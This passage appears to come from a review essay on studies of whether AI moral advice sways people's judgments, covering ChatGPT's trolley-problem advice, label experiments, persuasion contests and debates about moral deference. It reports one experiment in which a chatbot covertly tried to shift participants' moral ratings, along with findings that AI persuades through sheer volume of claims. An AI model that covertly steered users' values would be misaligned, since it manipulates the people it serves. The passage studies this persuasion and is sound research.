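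In the last study, 302 participants judged whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company. They answered on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 fully favoured the AI. The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing labour standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. In explaining their answers, 35% of the group asked about applying standards mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of the group asked about setting them. The second group more often said that moral questions need a human.

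People therefore found AI more acceptable as a checker than as a decision-maker, but they did not prefer it to a human even as a checker, since 46.9 is close to an even split. Nyilasy and colleagues make the stronger claim that consumers rate AI above humans in compliance roles. That was true in the earlier studies, where the human was an executive at a company with a financial reason to cheat. The preference for AI disappeared in the last study, which dropped the word "executive", so some of it may have been distrust of executives. The earlier studies also mostly asked about buying things, which is very different from taking moral advice.

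Someone who asks a chatbot about the laptop wants help with a decision, and no rule settles how much a promise to an uncle is worth. Still, the seller might like that the chatbot has no stake in the outcome, since a sister may want to keep the peace at family dinners and the stranger wants the laptop. But the company behind the chatbot gains when users come back, and preference training rewards answers that people like, so the chatbot's lack of a stake doesn't guarantee impartial advice.

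### Expecting a clever machine to be good

People may expect an AI to be more moral if they think it is intelligent. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, gave 331 people in Britain one of two accounts, in which experts predicted either that AI would surpass human intelligence or that it would never come close. Those who read that AI would surpass human intelligence expected it to be more moral (3.20 against 2.57 on a seven-point scale) and trusted it more. But they also thought it more dangerous, and still expected it to be less moral than the average person.

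The article reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. One examined what people mean when they call a clever machine moral. Participants read about a person or an AI that was bad at achieving its goals and then, after a scientific breakthrough, became extremely good at it. They expected the improved person or AI to understand moral norms better, which is reasonable. They also expected it to care more about being fair and avoiding harm, and this expectation of care rose about twice as much for the AI as for the person.

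Nothing in the description supported that second expectation. According to the orthogonality thesis, from AI safety research, a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone is no evidence of good motives. Some philosophers disagree because they think a rational agent who understands what is right will want to do it. Myers and Everett do not try to settle the dispute. They note that more capable models currently tend to match human moral judgments better, but they attribute this to developers' efforts to make the models behave well. People who infer good motives from intelligence may therefore be roughly right today but wrong about a model whose developer skipped that work.

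This could matter for moral advice because readers in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment thought GPT-4's passages came from the more intelligent author. If they had known the author was an AI, its apparent intelligence might have made them think better of its motives. However, participants in these studies read about imaginary agents, not moral arguments, so we don't know whether a well-written argument has this effect.

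### Whether a label protects readers

People reliably rate an adviser lower when it is labeled as AI, but the label seems to have a much weaker effect on how much the advice influences them. Landes and colleagues found that people trusted human advisers more but were no more persuaded by them. Myers and Everett describe a 2023 experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl in which ChatGPT's advice influenced judgments equally whether it was labeled as human or AI. Someone can say they don't trust chatbots and still find a chatbot's advice convincing or convenient.

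Even if a label reduced an AI's influence, it would protect readers only if it made them reject bad advice more often than good. If a label made readers 10% less likely to follow any AI advice, they would follow less sound advice and less faulty advice by the same proportion. None of the labeling experiments described here compared advice the researchers knew to be faulty with advice they knew to be sound, so they cannot show whether a label makes readers look harder for mistakes.

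Labels correct false beliefs about authorship. Readers in *A moral Turing test* misjudged the author in about a third of cases, and they agreed more with texts they thought a human had written. Without a label, readers can therefore agree more with an LLM's argument because they mistake it for a human's. Readers who know that a chatbot wrote a reply also know that it has never met the people the reply discusses.

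Meincke and colleagues worry that early disclosure may put people off good advice. They suggest that organisations could show AI and expert advice side by side and let people consider the arguments before learning who wrote them, though they admit that this raises questions about manipulation. Delaying the label would give all the arguments a fairer hearing, including the bad ones, and readers might make up their minds before learning the source.

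## How far AI moral advice changes people's judgments

Suppose a researcher shows readers a paragraph in which ChatGPT advises the laptop seller to keep the promise. The researcher tells half of them that ChatGPT wrote it and the other half, falsely, that an ethicist did. If both groups' judgments shift equally far towards the uncle, the label made no difference. This experiment tests only the effect of the label. It can't show whether ChatGPT argues better than an ethicist, because both groups read ChatGPT's advice.

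Only authorship tests, which compare arguments written by people with arguments written by an AI, can show whether AI arguments persuade more. Experiments with no human adviser, real or invented, can show only that AI advice has an effect. The research on moral advice consists mostly of these experiments and label tests, which vary whether advice is attributed to a person or an AI, while the authorship tests mostly concern public policy.

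### ChatGPT on both sides of the trolley problem

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers of each kind. A week later, they showed one answer to each of 1,851 US residents, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". They asked each person for a verdict on either the standard trolley problem (the switch case) or pushing a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley (the bridge case).

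The advice influenced people's judgments in both cases, under both labels. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports the percentages of participants in the 2023 experiment who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Adviser named | Advice to push | Advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
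| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |

A gap of 38 points means that at least 38 in 100 of these readers would have given a different verdict if they had received the opposite advice. That is a large effect for a few sentences, and ChatGPT might just as easily have given the opposite advice. The researchers call the effect almost the same under both labels. That description fits the bridge case less well, because the gap there was 17 points smaller when readers knew the advice came from ChatGPT, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). In the switch case, the label made no detectable difference.

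The figures cover only the 767 of 1,851 participants (41%) who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, a restriction the researchers had planned. People who could not remember the advice probably did not follow it, so the effect across all participants was probably smaller. The experiment also had no group that judged without advice, so it cannot show how far each piece of advice moved people from the view they would otherwise have held.

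Participants underestimated how much the advice affected them. When the researchers asked whether they would have made the same judgment without it, 80% said yes. Many of them may have been right, since someone who already opposed pushing the stranger could have reached that judgment without ChatGPT. The judgments that participants claimed they would have made are better evidence. If people could discount the advice, these claimed judgments would have been about the same whichever advice they had read. Instead, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have favoured it anyway. This gap was significantly smaller than the gap in actual judgments only for the "moral advisor" in the bridge case. Participants saw more influence on others than on themselves, as only 67% thought that other people would have made the same judgment without advice.

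*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did. Some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, were hard to change with either. People with a stronger fear of making wrong decisions were more open to advice from both sources, but openness was unrelated to how much people trusted AI.

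### Four studies from Regensburg

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, reports four studies and concludes that AI advice was as persuasive as human advice in all of them. The two studies with the most relevant detail tested the effect of labeling advice as AI or human. In one, ChatGPT wrote all the advice, including the advice that participants believed came from a moral expert. In the other, identical texts appeared under both labels. In both studies, the label hardly affected how persuasive the advice was.

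The largest study had 1,168 participants, mostly students, who chose between two options in sacrificial and other dilemmas. Some received advice labeled as coming from an AI or an expert, while a control group received none. Deontological advice, which appeals to duties and prohibitions such as the one against killing, raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% under the AI label and 78% under the expert label. For a typical participant and dilemma, the probability of that choice rose from about 42% to about 56%. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect under either label.

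Overall, participants chose the recommended option about 54% of the time. Wolff assigned the advice at random, so people who ignored it would have matched it half the time. The result is consistent with about 9% of answers copying the advice and the rest ignoring it, a much weaker influence than in the bridge case.

Wolff suggests that utilitarian advice failed because its supporting arguments drew attention to the harm. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, in which the advice to push the stranger also came with arguments and most readers agreed with it. The choice of dilemmas may matter more. Two of the eight dilemmas in Wolff's analysis had no moral content (one was about taking a train or a bus), and it is unclear what a deontological choice would be in those two.

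In one study of everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice changed people's decisions. In another study, participants received advice from a human and an AI at the same time. When the two disagreed, participants relied on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, not on who gave it.

The last study is the most useful for measuring persuasion, because its 358 participants made a decision before they saw any advice. They then read two sentences of advice attributed to ChatGPT or a previous participant, and used a slider to show which option they now favoured. Participants reversed their first decision in 85 of the 569 cases (15%) where the advice opposed it. The table shows how often this happened in each dilemma.

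| Dilemma | Advice favoured duty or altruism | Advice favoured sacrifice or self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 32% (10 of 31) | 5% (5 of 103) |
| Switch | 13% (7 of 52) | 13% (12 of 91) |
| Helping a neighbour | 35% (17 of 48) | 11% (11 of 97) |
| Giving to a homeless man | 25% (14 of 57) | 10% (9 of 90) |

Except in the switch dilemma, people gave up a selfish or utilitarian choice more readily than an altruistic or deontological one. Wolff attributes this to advice working as a social corrective, pulling people back towards accepted norms. But the altruistic or deontological option was also the more popular first choice in all four dilemmas, so people who chose the other option may have been less sure of it. In the everyday dilemmas, the difference could also be due to chance.

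People were also more likely to reverse a decision when they rated the advice as helpful. They gave that rating along with their new decision, so some may have called the advice helpful because it had changed their minds.

Reversals were slightly more common under the human label (16.7%) than the AI label (13.1%). The difference was not significant, but there were so few reversals that the true rate could still be about nine percentage points higher under the human label. Some reversals would have happened without any opposing advice. In the everyday dilemmas, an estimated 3% to 7% of people changed their decision even after advice that supported it, according to Wolff's model.

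Wolff also concludes that people who kept their decision still moved towards the advice on the slider, but the analysis does not support this. It compares two groups who were each advised against their initial choice, and those initial choices were opposite. Because participants used the slider only once, after the advice, there is no way to tell how far they had moved.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared AI influence with pressure from a human group. Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same unusual answers to trolley-type dilemmas. Others heard answers in a robotic voice that supposedly came from an AI, with or without reasons. The researchers conclude that the AI with reasons was about as influential as the group. The study doesn't isolate the effect of labelling advice as AI, because the two sources also differed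 in number, presence and whether they gave reasons. Nor does it test the effect of AI authorship, because the researchers scripted both sources. They also count closeness to a control group's answers as conformity, which is puzzling because the actors and the AI had opposed those answers.

### Chatbots that argue for a side

Chatbot users can object and ask questions, which they cannot do with a printed paragraph. In two studies from April 2026, participants discussed moral cases with an LLM. Neither study included a human persuader, so they cannot show whether a person would have been as persuasive.

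Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults in Hong Kong. On a nine-point scale, participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a neutral chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above five and for a stricter view if it was below five. Participants rated the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 did so once more about two weeks later. The table covers the 26 people with ratings in all three conditions.

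| Chatbot | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The researchers report immediate effects of d = 1.58 for the stricter chatbot and d = 0.74 for the lenient one. Cohen's d is the size of a change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. But the lenient chatbot moved the average rating by only 0.39 points out of nine. The effect looks large because people's initial ratings were close together, with a standard deviation of 0.76. Dividing 0.39 by 0.76 gives about 0.5, so the researchers must have used a different measure of spread to get 0.74. The stricter chatbot's effect of 1.25 points is sizeable by any of these measures, but it comes from a sample of 26 people.

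Small samples produce unstable estimates, and a small study usually finds a significant effect only if the estimate happens to be large. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the change. People who rate an act unusually high on one occasion tend to rate it lower the next time, and unusually low ratings tend to rise, with or without a chatbot. The persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to move anyway. The neutral condition would not necessarily reveal this, because it averaged high and low ratings together and their movements could cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

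They also say that the effect grew over two weeks, with d rising to 1.04 for leniency and above 2 for strictness. But the average ratings moved by only another 0.13 and 0.23 points, and neither change was statistically significant. They report that d rose from 0.18 to 0.41 in a direct comparison with the neutral chatbot, but their averages and standard deviations for that comparison imply that it fell from about 0.85 to about 0.49. The results suggest that some of the change lasted, but don't show that it grew.

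The results for punishment were mixed, although the abstract says the effects did not extend to it. Judgments of how severely to punish the wrongdoer shifted slightly straight after the conversations (p = 0.026), and this overall shift had disappeared two weeks later. But by then, people who had heard the case for a stricter view wanted more punishment than they had at the start. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view without finding it less likeable.

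The other study, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), had a larger sample and a better comparison. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason as a deontologist and another as a utilitarian. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions, assigned at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without help.

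The researchers scored the answers using process dissociation, which measures the two moral inclinations separately. In some dilemmas a harmful act produces the better overall result, and in others it does not. A utilitarian rejects the harm only in the second kind, whereas a strict deontologist rejects it in both. The utilitarian score, U, is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when harm does not produce the better result, minus the share they reject when it does. The deontological score is the share they reject when harm produces the better result, divided by 1 − U. Someone who rejects 80% of the harmful acts that do not produce the better result and 50% of those that do has a utilitarian score of 0.30 and a deontological score of 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71.

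Each version of GPT-4o raised the score for its own kind of reasoning and left the other score about the same.

| Difference between the two groups | After the discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological score | d = 0.90 | d = 0.53 |
| Utilitarian score | d = 0.98 | d = 0.73 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.90 means that the average person in the higher group scores higher than about 82% of the other group, and a d of 0.53 means about 70%. In a second experiment, the conversations also affected how people evaluated social and political policies.

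This is the better evidence that an LLM can shift moral judgments for a couple of weeks, because chance, rather than people's earlier answers, determined which way the LLM pushed them. Lyu and colleagues go further and say that participants internalised the principles. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, after an average of about 49 exchanges about them. Some may have remembered their conclusions about these dilemmas without adopting principles they would apply to new ones. The policy results are some evidence against this explanation.

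### AI against human persuaders

Studies outside ethics that compare the persuasiveness of messages by LLMs and by people have given mixed results. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (2025) pools such studies. The average difference was almost zero (g = 0.02, a measure similar to d), but results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), messages by LLMs and by ordinary people had small effects of similar size on support for policies such as a public smoking ban. Carrasco-Farré's comparison of Claude with human authors also found the two about equally persuasive.

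LLMs did much better in live conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about something unrelated.

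| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. After further coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

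The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, how far opinions moved was closely correlated with the number of claims, more so than with the number of accurate claims. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims a partner made was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

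In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or to a chatbot about something unrelated. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The experiment measured people's behavior, though the stakes were small.

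Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

### What carries over to moral questions

Many policy questions have a moral side, so the results are relevant to moral persuasion. But an advantage that comes from making many factual claims should matter most when facts are in dispute. Someone unsure whether to eat meat might change their mind after reading 37 claims about farming, but the laptop case depends on few facts. An LLM could still give the seller many considerations, though nobody has shown that this works as well as giving people many facts.

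The donation experiment is closer to ethics, since many people think they ought to give to charity, but it didn't measure whether participants thought they had a duty to give. Claude may have convinced them that a few pence would do some good, or made it awkward to refuse, without changing any moral judgment. Claude was also trying to persuade people who hadn't asked for its opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may be more receptive, but most chatbots don't have instructions to persuade the user.

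The experiment with the slower AI is also relevant to the blind comparisons. GPT-4's passages in the study by Aharoni and colleagues were only about 400 characters long, so they could not have benefited from volume. If AI has no other persuasive advantage, passages of that length might earn better ratings than a person's without changing more people's minds.

None of the studies described here directly compares how much moral arguments written by people and by an LLM change readers' judgments. *A moral Turing test* comes closest, as its participants read justifications by both, but it recorded only whether they agreed with them.

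Such an experiment would not be hard to run. People and an LLM would write advice for the same everyday dilemmas, on both sides of each question. Readers would judge each dilemma before and after reading one piece of advice, which the researchers would randomly label as written by a person or an AI. The researchers could then measure the effects of authorship and label separately. Another group would judge twice without advice, to show how often people change their minds anyway. The researchers could also limit the length of the advice for half the readers, to test whether any persuasive advantage the AI has depends on writing more.

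## Weighing the reasons or deferring to the adviser

Suppose two people ask a chatbot about the laptop, and its reply persuades both to keep the promise. The first reads that the uncle is counting on the deal, thinks it over and agrees that this matters more than $100. The second keeps the promise because the chatbot recommended it. An experiment that compared their judgments before and after the advice would record the same change in both.

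The second seller's response is moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it rather than because one sees the reasons for it. Deference becomes a disadvantage when circumstances change. If the uncle mentions that he has seen a laptop he likes better, the first seller will realise that the reason for keeping the promise has weakened and can offer to call off the deal. The second seller has only the chatbot's verdict and must ask again. Having looked at the reasons, the first seller is also more likely to notice bad advice.

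### Why philosophers distrust moral deference

Hardly anyone objects to deferring to others about facts. Most people who believe that matter has more than four phases believe it because a physicist said so. But moral deference makes many philosophers uneasy. *A plea for moral deference* lists words they have used for it, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) relies on Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions just as easily. Many people would find it odd to rely on this app, even if its answers were as accurate as the maps.

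One explanation is that each person is responsible for working out what is right. Howell thinks this only raises the question of why they are responsible. His own explanation is that moral deference shows a lack of virtue or makes virtue harder to acquire. An honest person notices that the uncle is counting on the deal and minds letting him down. Someone who needs an app to point this out lacks that sensitivity, and may never develop it if they always rely on the app.

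Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), argues that adults have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts or take other people's word on moral questions. Her argument depends on the value of moral understanding. According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Hills thinks this understanding consists of the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. A seller who is only told that breaking a certain promise is wrong may come to know it, but still be unable to explain why or judge a slightly different case.

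Kant held that a right act has moral worth only if the person does it because it is their duty. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains that Hills and another philosopher, Sarah McGrath, consider deference incompatible with morally worthy action. On their view, a seller who keeps the promise only because a chatbot said so does the right thing but deserves little credit for it.

Howell's objection is strongest against a habit of deferring, since one question about a laptop will hardly damage anyone's character. Hills's objection applies even to a single question. But *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that her account is too narrow, because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters for moral understanding. Someone whose relative has broken a promise to them may understand the uncle's position in a way that no explanation conveys. If so, even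 readers who weigh a chatbot's reasons carefully may lack this understanding.

### When deferring might be right

In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) argues, by contrast, that people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, and that this sometimes makes it admirable, or even obligatory, to defer to a moral expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seller judges such cases correctly 70% of the time and a wise friend 90%. If the seller cannot follow the friend's reasons, deferring cuts the risk of wronging the uncle from 30% to 10%. If the seller refused to defer for the sake of their own moral growth, the uncle would bear the extra risk.

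*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies more moderately to Hills. It accepts that taking someone's word gives knowledge at best, not understanding, but argues that this makes deference less than ideal rather than bad. People wouldn't necessarily understand more if they ignored reliable advice. A seller who accepts the friend's verdict can still work out afterwards why it is right.

These are good replies, but they assume an adviser who is more reliable than the person deferring, and that person needs some grounds for thinking so. ChatGPT was not such an adviser in 2022, when it argued both for and against the same sacrifice. A current model may judge some cases better than some of its users do, but they can't tell which cases from its fluency.

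Readers who weigh the reasons for themselves avoid most of the problem, because they don't need to know whether the adviser is reliable. Experiments on moral advice can therefore test whether people respond to the reasons, and whether those who defer at least consider the adviser's reliability.

### Arguments and cues

In the elaboration likelihood model, psychologists similarly distinguish between responding to an argument's strength and relying on cues, which can include the adviser's expertise.

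This doesn't quite match the philosophers' distinction. A patient who researches a surgeon's record for a week and then takes her word about an operation has thought hard and still deferred. A reader may also be impressed by four tidy sentences without following them, and so rely on a cue from the advice rather than on anything they know about the adviser. People can also weigh reasons and defer at the same time, giving some weight to a friend's reasons and some to the fact that a friend who is usually right believes them.

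### The philosopher, the chatbot and the potted plants

Landes and colleagues designed three studies to find out whether people were weighing the reasons or deferring to the adviser. In the first, 189 people in Britain judged six everyday dilemmas after reading GPT-4o's advice. The advice was either altruistic, favouring the other person, or egoistic, favouring one's own interest. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

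On the 100-point slider, average judgments after altruistic and egoistic advice differed by about 13 points under one label and 15 under the other. Participants nevertheless rated the philosopher as more reliable, and as more trustworthy when he gave altruistic advice. If they had been deferring to the adviser they trusted more, the philosopher should have had more influence.

The study was too small to show that the two advisers had equal influence. The 95% confidence interval calculated from its figures runs from a difference of about 13 points between the labels in one direction to 9 in the other, so one adviser could have had much more influence than the other. The larger label experiments described earlier are better evidence that the label matters little.

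The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. First, 490 people judged either the laptop case or one about a used car, along with some other dilemmas. They then put their own questions to a system called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give half the participants useful answers and the rest nonsense. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily "interpretive dance sessions" and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants then saw their original dilemma again, with one of the passages from the first study as AdviceAI's recommendation, and gave a new judgment.

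The table shows how far the average judgment moved, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Recommendation | After useful answers | After nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 6 points towards altruism | 11 points towards altruism |
| Egoistic | 18 points towards self-interest | 18 points towards self-interest |

AdviceAI was as persuasive after giving nonsensical answers as after giving useful ones. The gap between the effects of altruistic and egoistic advice was larger after the nonsensical answers, though that could be due to chance. But participants who had seen those answers trusted AdviceAI less at the end and said they were less willing to follow its advice.

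Landes and colleagues report an average change of 18.5 points, but this counts movement in either direction, including away from the advice. By the same measure, judgments changed by 22.2 points after egoistic advice and 14.8 after altruistic advice. This difference doesn't show that egoistic arguments are more persuasive, because judgments may have had less room to move towards altruism. In the third study, participants began at about 25 on a scale from −50 to 50, so they could move 75 points towards self-interest but only 25 towards altruism. The same limit would apply to the second study if its starting point was similar.

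The effects may also be larger than those of most everyday advice. In the first study, advice labelled as ChatGPT's had a statistically significant effect in only three of the six dilemmas, and the researchers chose the laptop and used-car dilemmas from those three.

Participants may have judged the final recommendation on its own merits. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the quality of the nonsense at −33, but their rating of AdviceAI rose to about 1 once it had given sensible answers. The second study is therefore evidence against the idea that people defer to an adviser because of its record, but it cannot show whether they found the reasons convincing or merely thought the recommendation looked respectable.

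### Good reasons, no reasons and squirrels

The third study varied the reasons. All 663 participants used the helpful version of AdviceAI, and its final recommendation was always egoistic. One group read the original passage with its reasons. Another read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to keep the two texts about the same length. The last group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel "underappreciated" if sold for $200, or that fortune-telling squirrels supported the recommended sale.

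| Version | Average change in judgment |
|---|---|
| Original reasons | About 10 points towards self-interest |
| No reasons | 7 points towards self-interest |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points towards altruism |

Landes and colleagues report an average change of 8.4 points for the first two groups combined, from which the first figure in the table is derived. They found no significant difference between the two groups and conclude that participants were deferring, though not blindly. On their account, people follow a recommendation that "seems good enough", much as a programmer might run a chatbot's code after a quick glance, and reject it if something is obviously wrong.

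The study is weaker evidence against the influence of reasons than this conclusion suggests. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the 95% confidence interval for the difference of about three points at −1 to 7, so the reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of the bare recommendation.

The "good" reasons weren't especially good either. They came from the egoistic passages of the first study, whose readers rated that advice 39 out of 100 on average. A careful reader could consider "your uncle will likely understand" and give it no weight because it is a weak reason. Better reasons might have persuaded more people.

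Participants did notice the difference in reasons. Those who read the original passage agreed more strongly that AdviceAI had supported its recommendation well and that its reasons had made them rethink. Perceived quality was clearly higher with the original reasons, but any increase in persuasion was too small for the study to detect.

### The bridge without the argument

Krügel and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered test in May 2023, later published as *Justification optional*. They took two of ChatGPT's answers from their earlier experiment, one for sacrificing a person to save five and one against, and made a second version of each by deleting every sentence of argument. Each participant read one version, attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser, and said whether it was right to push the stranger off the bridge. The table shows the percentages who said yes among the 1,269 participants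 who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice.

| Adviser named | Argument included | Advice to push | Advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The argument didn't increase either adviser's influence. Averaged over the two advisers, the gap was 50 points with an argument and 56.5 without. The sample is large enough to make this informative, since a rough calculation suggests the argument could have widened the gap by about three points at most. This is stronger evidence than the squirrel study, although it covers a single sacrificial dilemma and two short arguments from an early version of ChatGPT.

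A striking number of people also approved of pushing the stranger after reading one sentence. Krügel and colleagues cite earlier research in which most people rejected it. But as in their earlier experiment, they had no group without advice and excluded people who misremembered the advice.

As in the laptop study, the argument improved the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without one, and the result for the moral advisor was similar. Plausibility ratings would have been a poor guide to which version persuaded more people.

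### Advice as a way out

Krügel and colleagues explain their results by the distress of a moral dilemma, in which people must choose between two bad options. Any advice offers relief, so people follow it whoever gives it and whether or not it includes reasons. They then justify the choice to themselves by appealing to the adviser's authority or the plausibility of the advice. The published abstract is more cautious than the preprint and says only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape".

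The researchers' evidence for this self-justification comes from the people who followed the advice. Those who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than those who followed the moral advisor rated the advisor's, but they rated the same advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 when it included an argument). The researchers infer that these people exaggerated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice to make up for its lack of authority.

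The researchers consider the reverse explanation, that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible, and dismiss it because the labels were assigned at random. But random assignment made the groups comparable only before they read the advice. The people who then followed it could still differ between groups. If people are wary of chatbots, those who follow one may be mostly those who found its advice especially convincing. Among all participants, plausibility ratings differed by only about 0.2 points between the labels, which fits either explanation.

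The idea that advice offers an escape is plausible for the bridge dilemma, and Ikeda's finding that people who fear making wrong decisions are more open to advice gives it some support. But Krügel and colleagues didn't measure distress or relief, or compare a hard dilemma with an easy one. Selling a laptop is not an agonising decision, and participants in the laptop study had already answered before the advice swayed them. The response to absurd reasons is also hard to explain this way, because people who would take any way out should have followed that advice too.

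Landes and colleagues' explanation, that people save effort by accepting whatever looks reasonable, fits the laptop results better. It also fits the bridge results, since ChatGPT's sentence was clear and had nothing obviously wrong with it. If people instead want relief, advice should influence them more as a choice becomes more painful. If they want to save effort, it should influence them less when they have a reason to think carefully, such as when a real uncle is involved.

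### The robotic voice

Venerina and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about reasons. In their experiment with the robotic voice, one group heard only the supposed AI's answers to the dilemmas. Another group also heard a sentence or two about an ethical principle, such as the idea that whether an act is permissible depends on the intention behind it. The researchers report that the AI had a much stronger influence when it gave reasons (d = 0.80).

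| | Landes and colleagues, third study | Krügel and colleagues | Venerina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Everyday dilemmas such as the laptop | Pushing a stranger off a bridge | 18 trolley-type dilemmas |
| Participants | 663 in Britain | 1,269 in the US | 83 in the two AI groups, in Russia |
| Advice | Text from a chatbot they had just used | Transcript of a chat | Spoken answers |
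| Measure | Change in each person's judgment | Verdict after the advice | Distance from a control group's answers |
| Effect of reasons | About 3 points out of 100, possibly chance | None found | 0.33 points on a five-point scale, direction unclear |

The main problem is still the measure, which counts closeness to the control group's answers as conformity, even though the AI opposed those answers. The answers of people who heard reasons differed from the control group's by an average of 1.23 points, compared with 1.56 for people who heard answers without reasons. Taken literally, these figures mean that reasons made people less likely to go along with the AI.

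The article is also inconsistent about what the AI recommended. Its methods section describes the scripted answers as deontological, yet one sample reason favours the option that "preserves more lives", and the discussion suggests the AI made people more utilitarian. Until the researchers clear this up, the result is weak evidence against the other two studies.

If their interpretation is correct, the difference in tasks could still explain the conflict. The AI gave deliberately unpopular answers to 12 of the 18 dilemmas. In interviews, people who had heard the answers without reasons called it undertrained or "a soulless machine", while some who had heard reasons thought it knew a lot about morality. The reasons may have kept the AI from seeming broken when its answers were strange. An AI that made a single sensible laptop recommendation would not seem broken even without reasons. On this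 account, people took the reasons partly as a sign of competence, so the effect of the reasons would not show that people had weighed them.

Venerina and colleagues also argue that the AI that gave reasons changed people's real opinions, because only 2.6% of the answers people gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote down, compared with 56% in the group facing six human actors. This suggests that people felt less social pressure from the AI. But people who ignore the AI will also give the same answer aloud and in writing, and the figure for the AI that gave no reasons was even lower, at 0.8%.

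### Whether people really deferred

Even if reasons add nothing to a recommendation, it does not follow that people deferred. A bare recommendation could move them in other ways.

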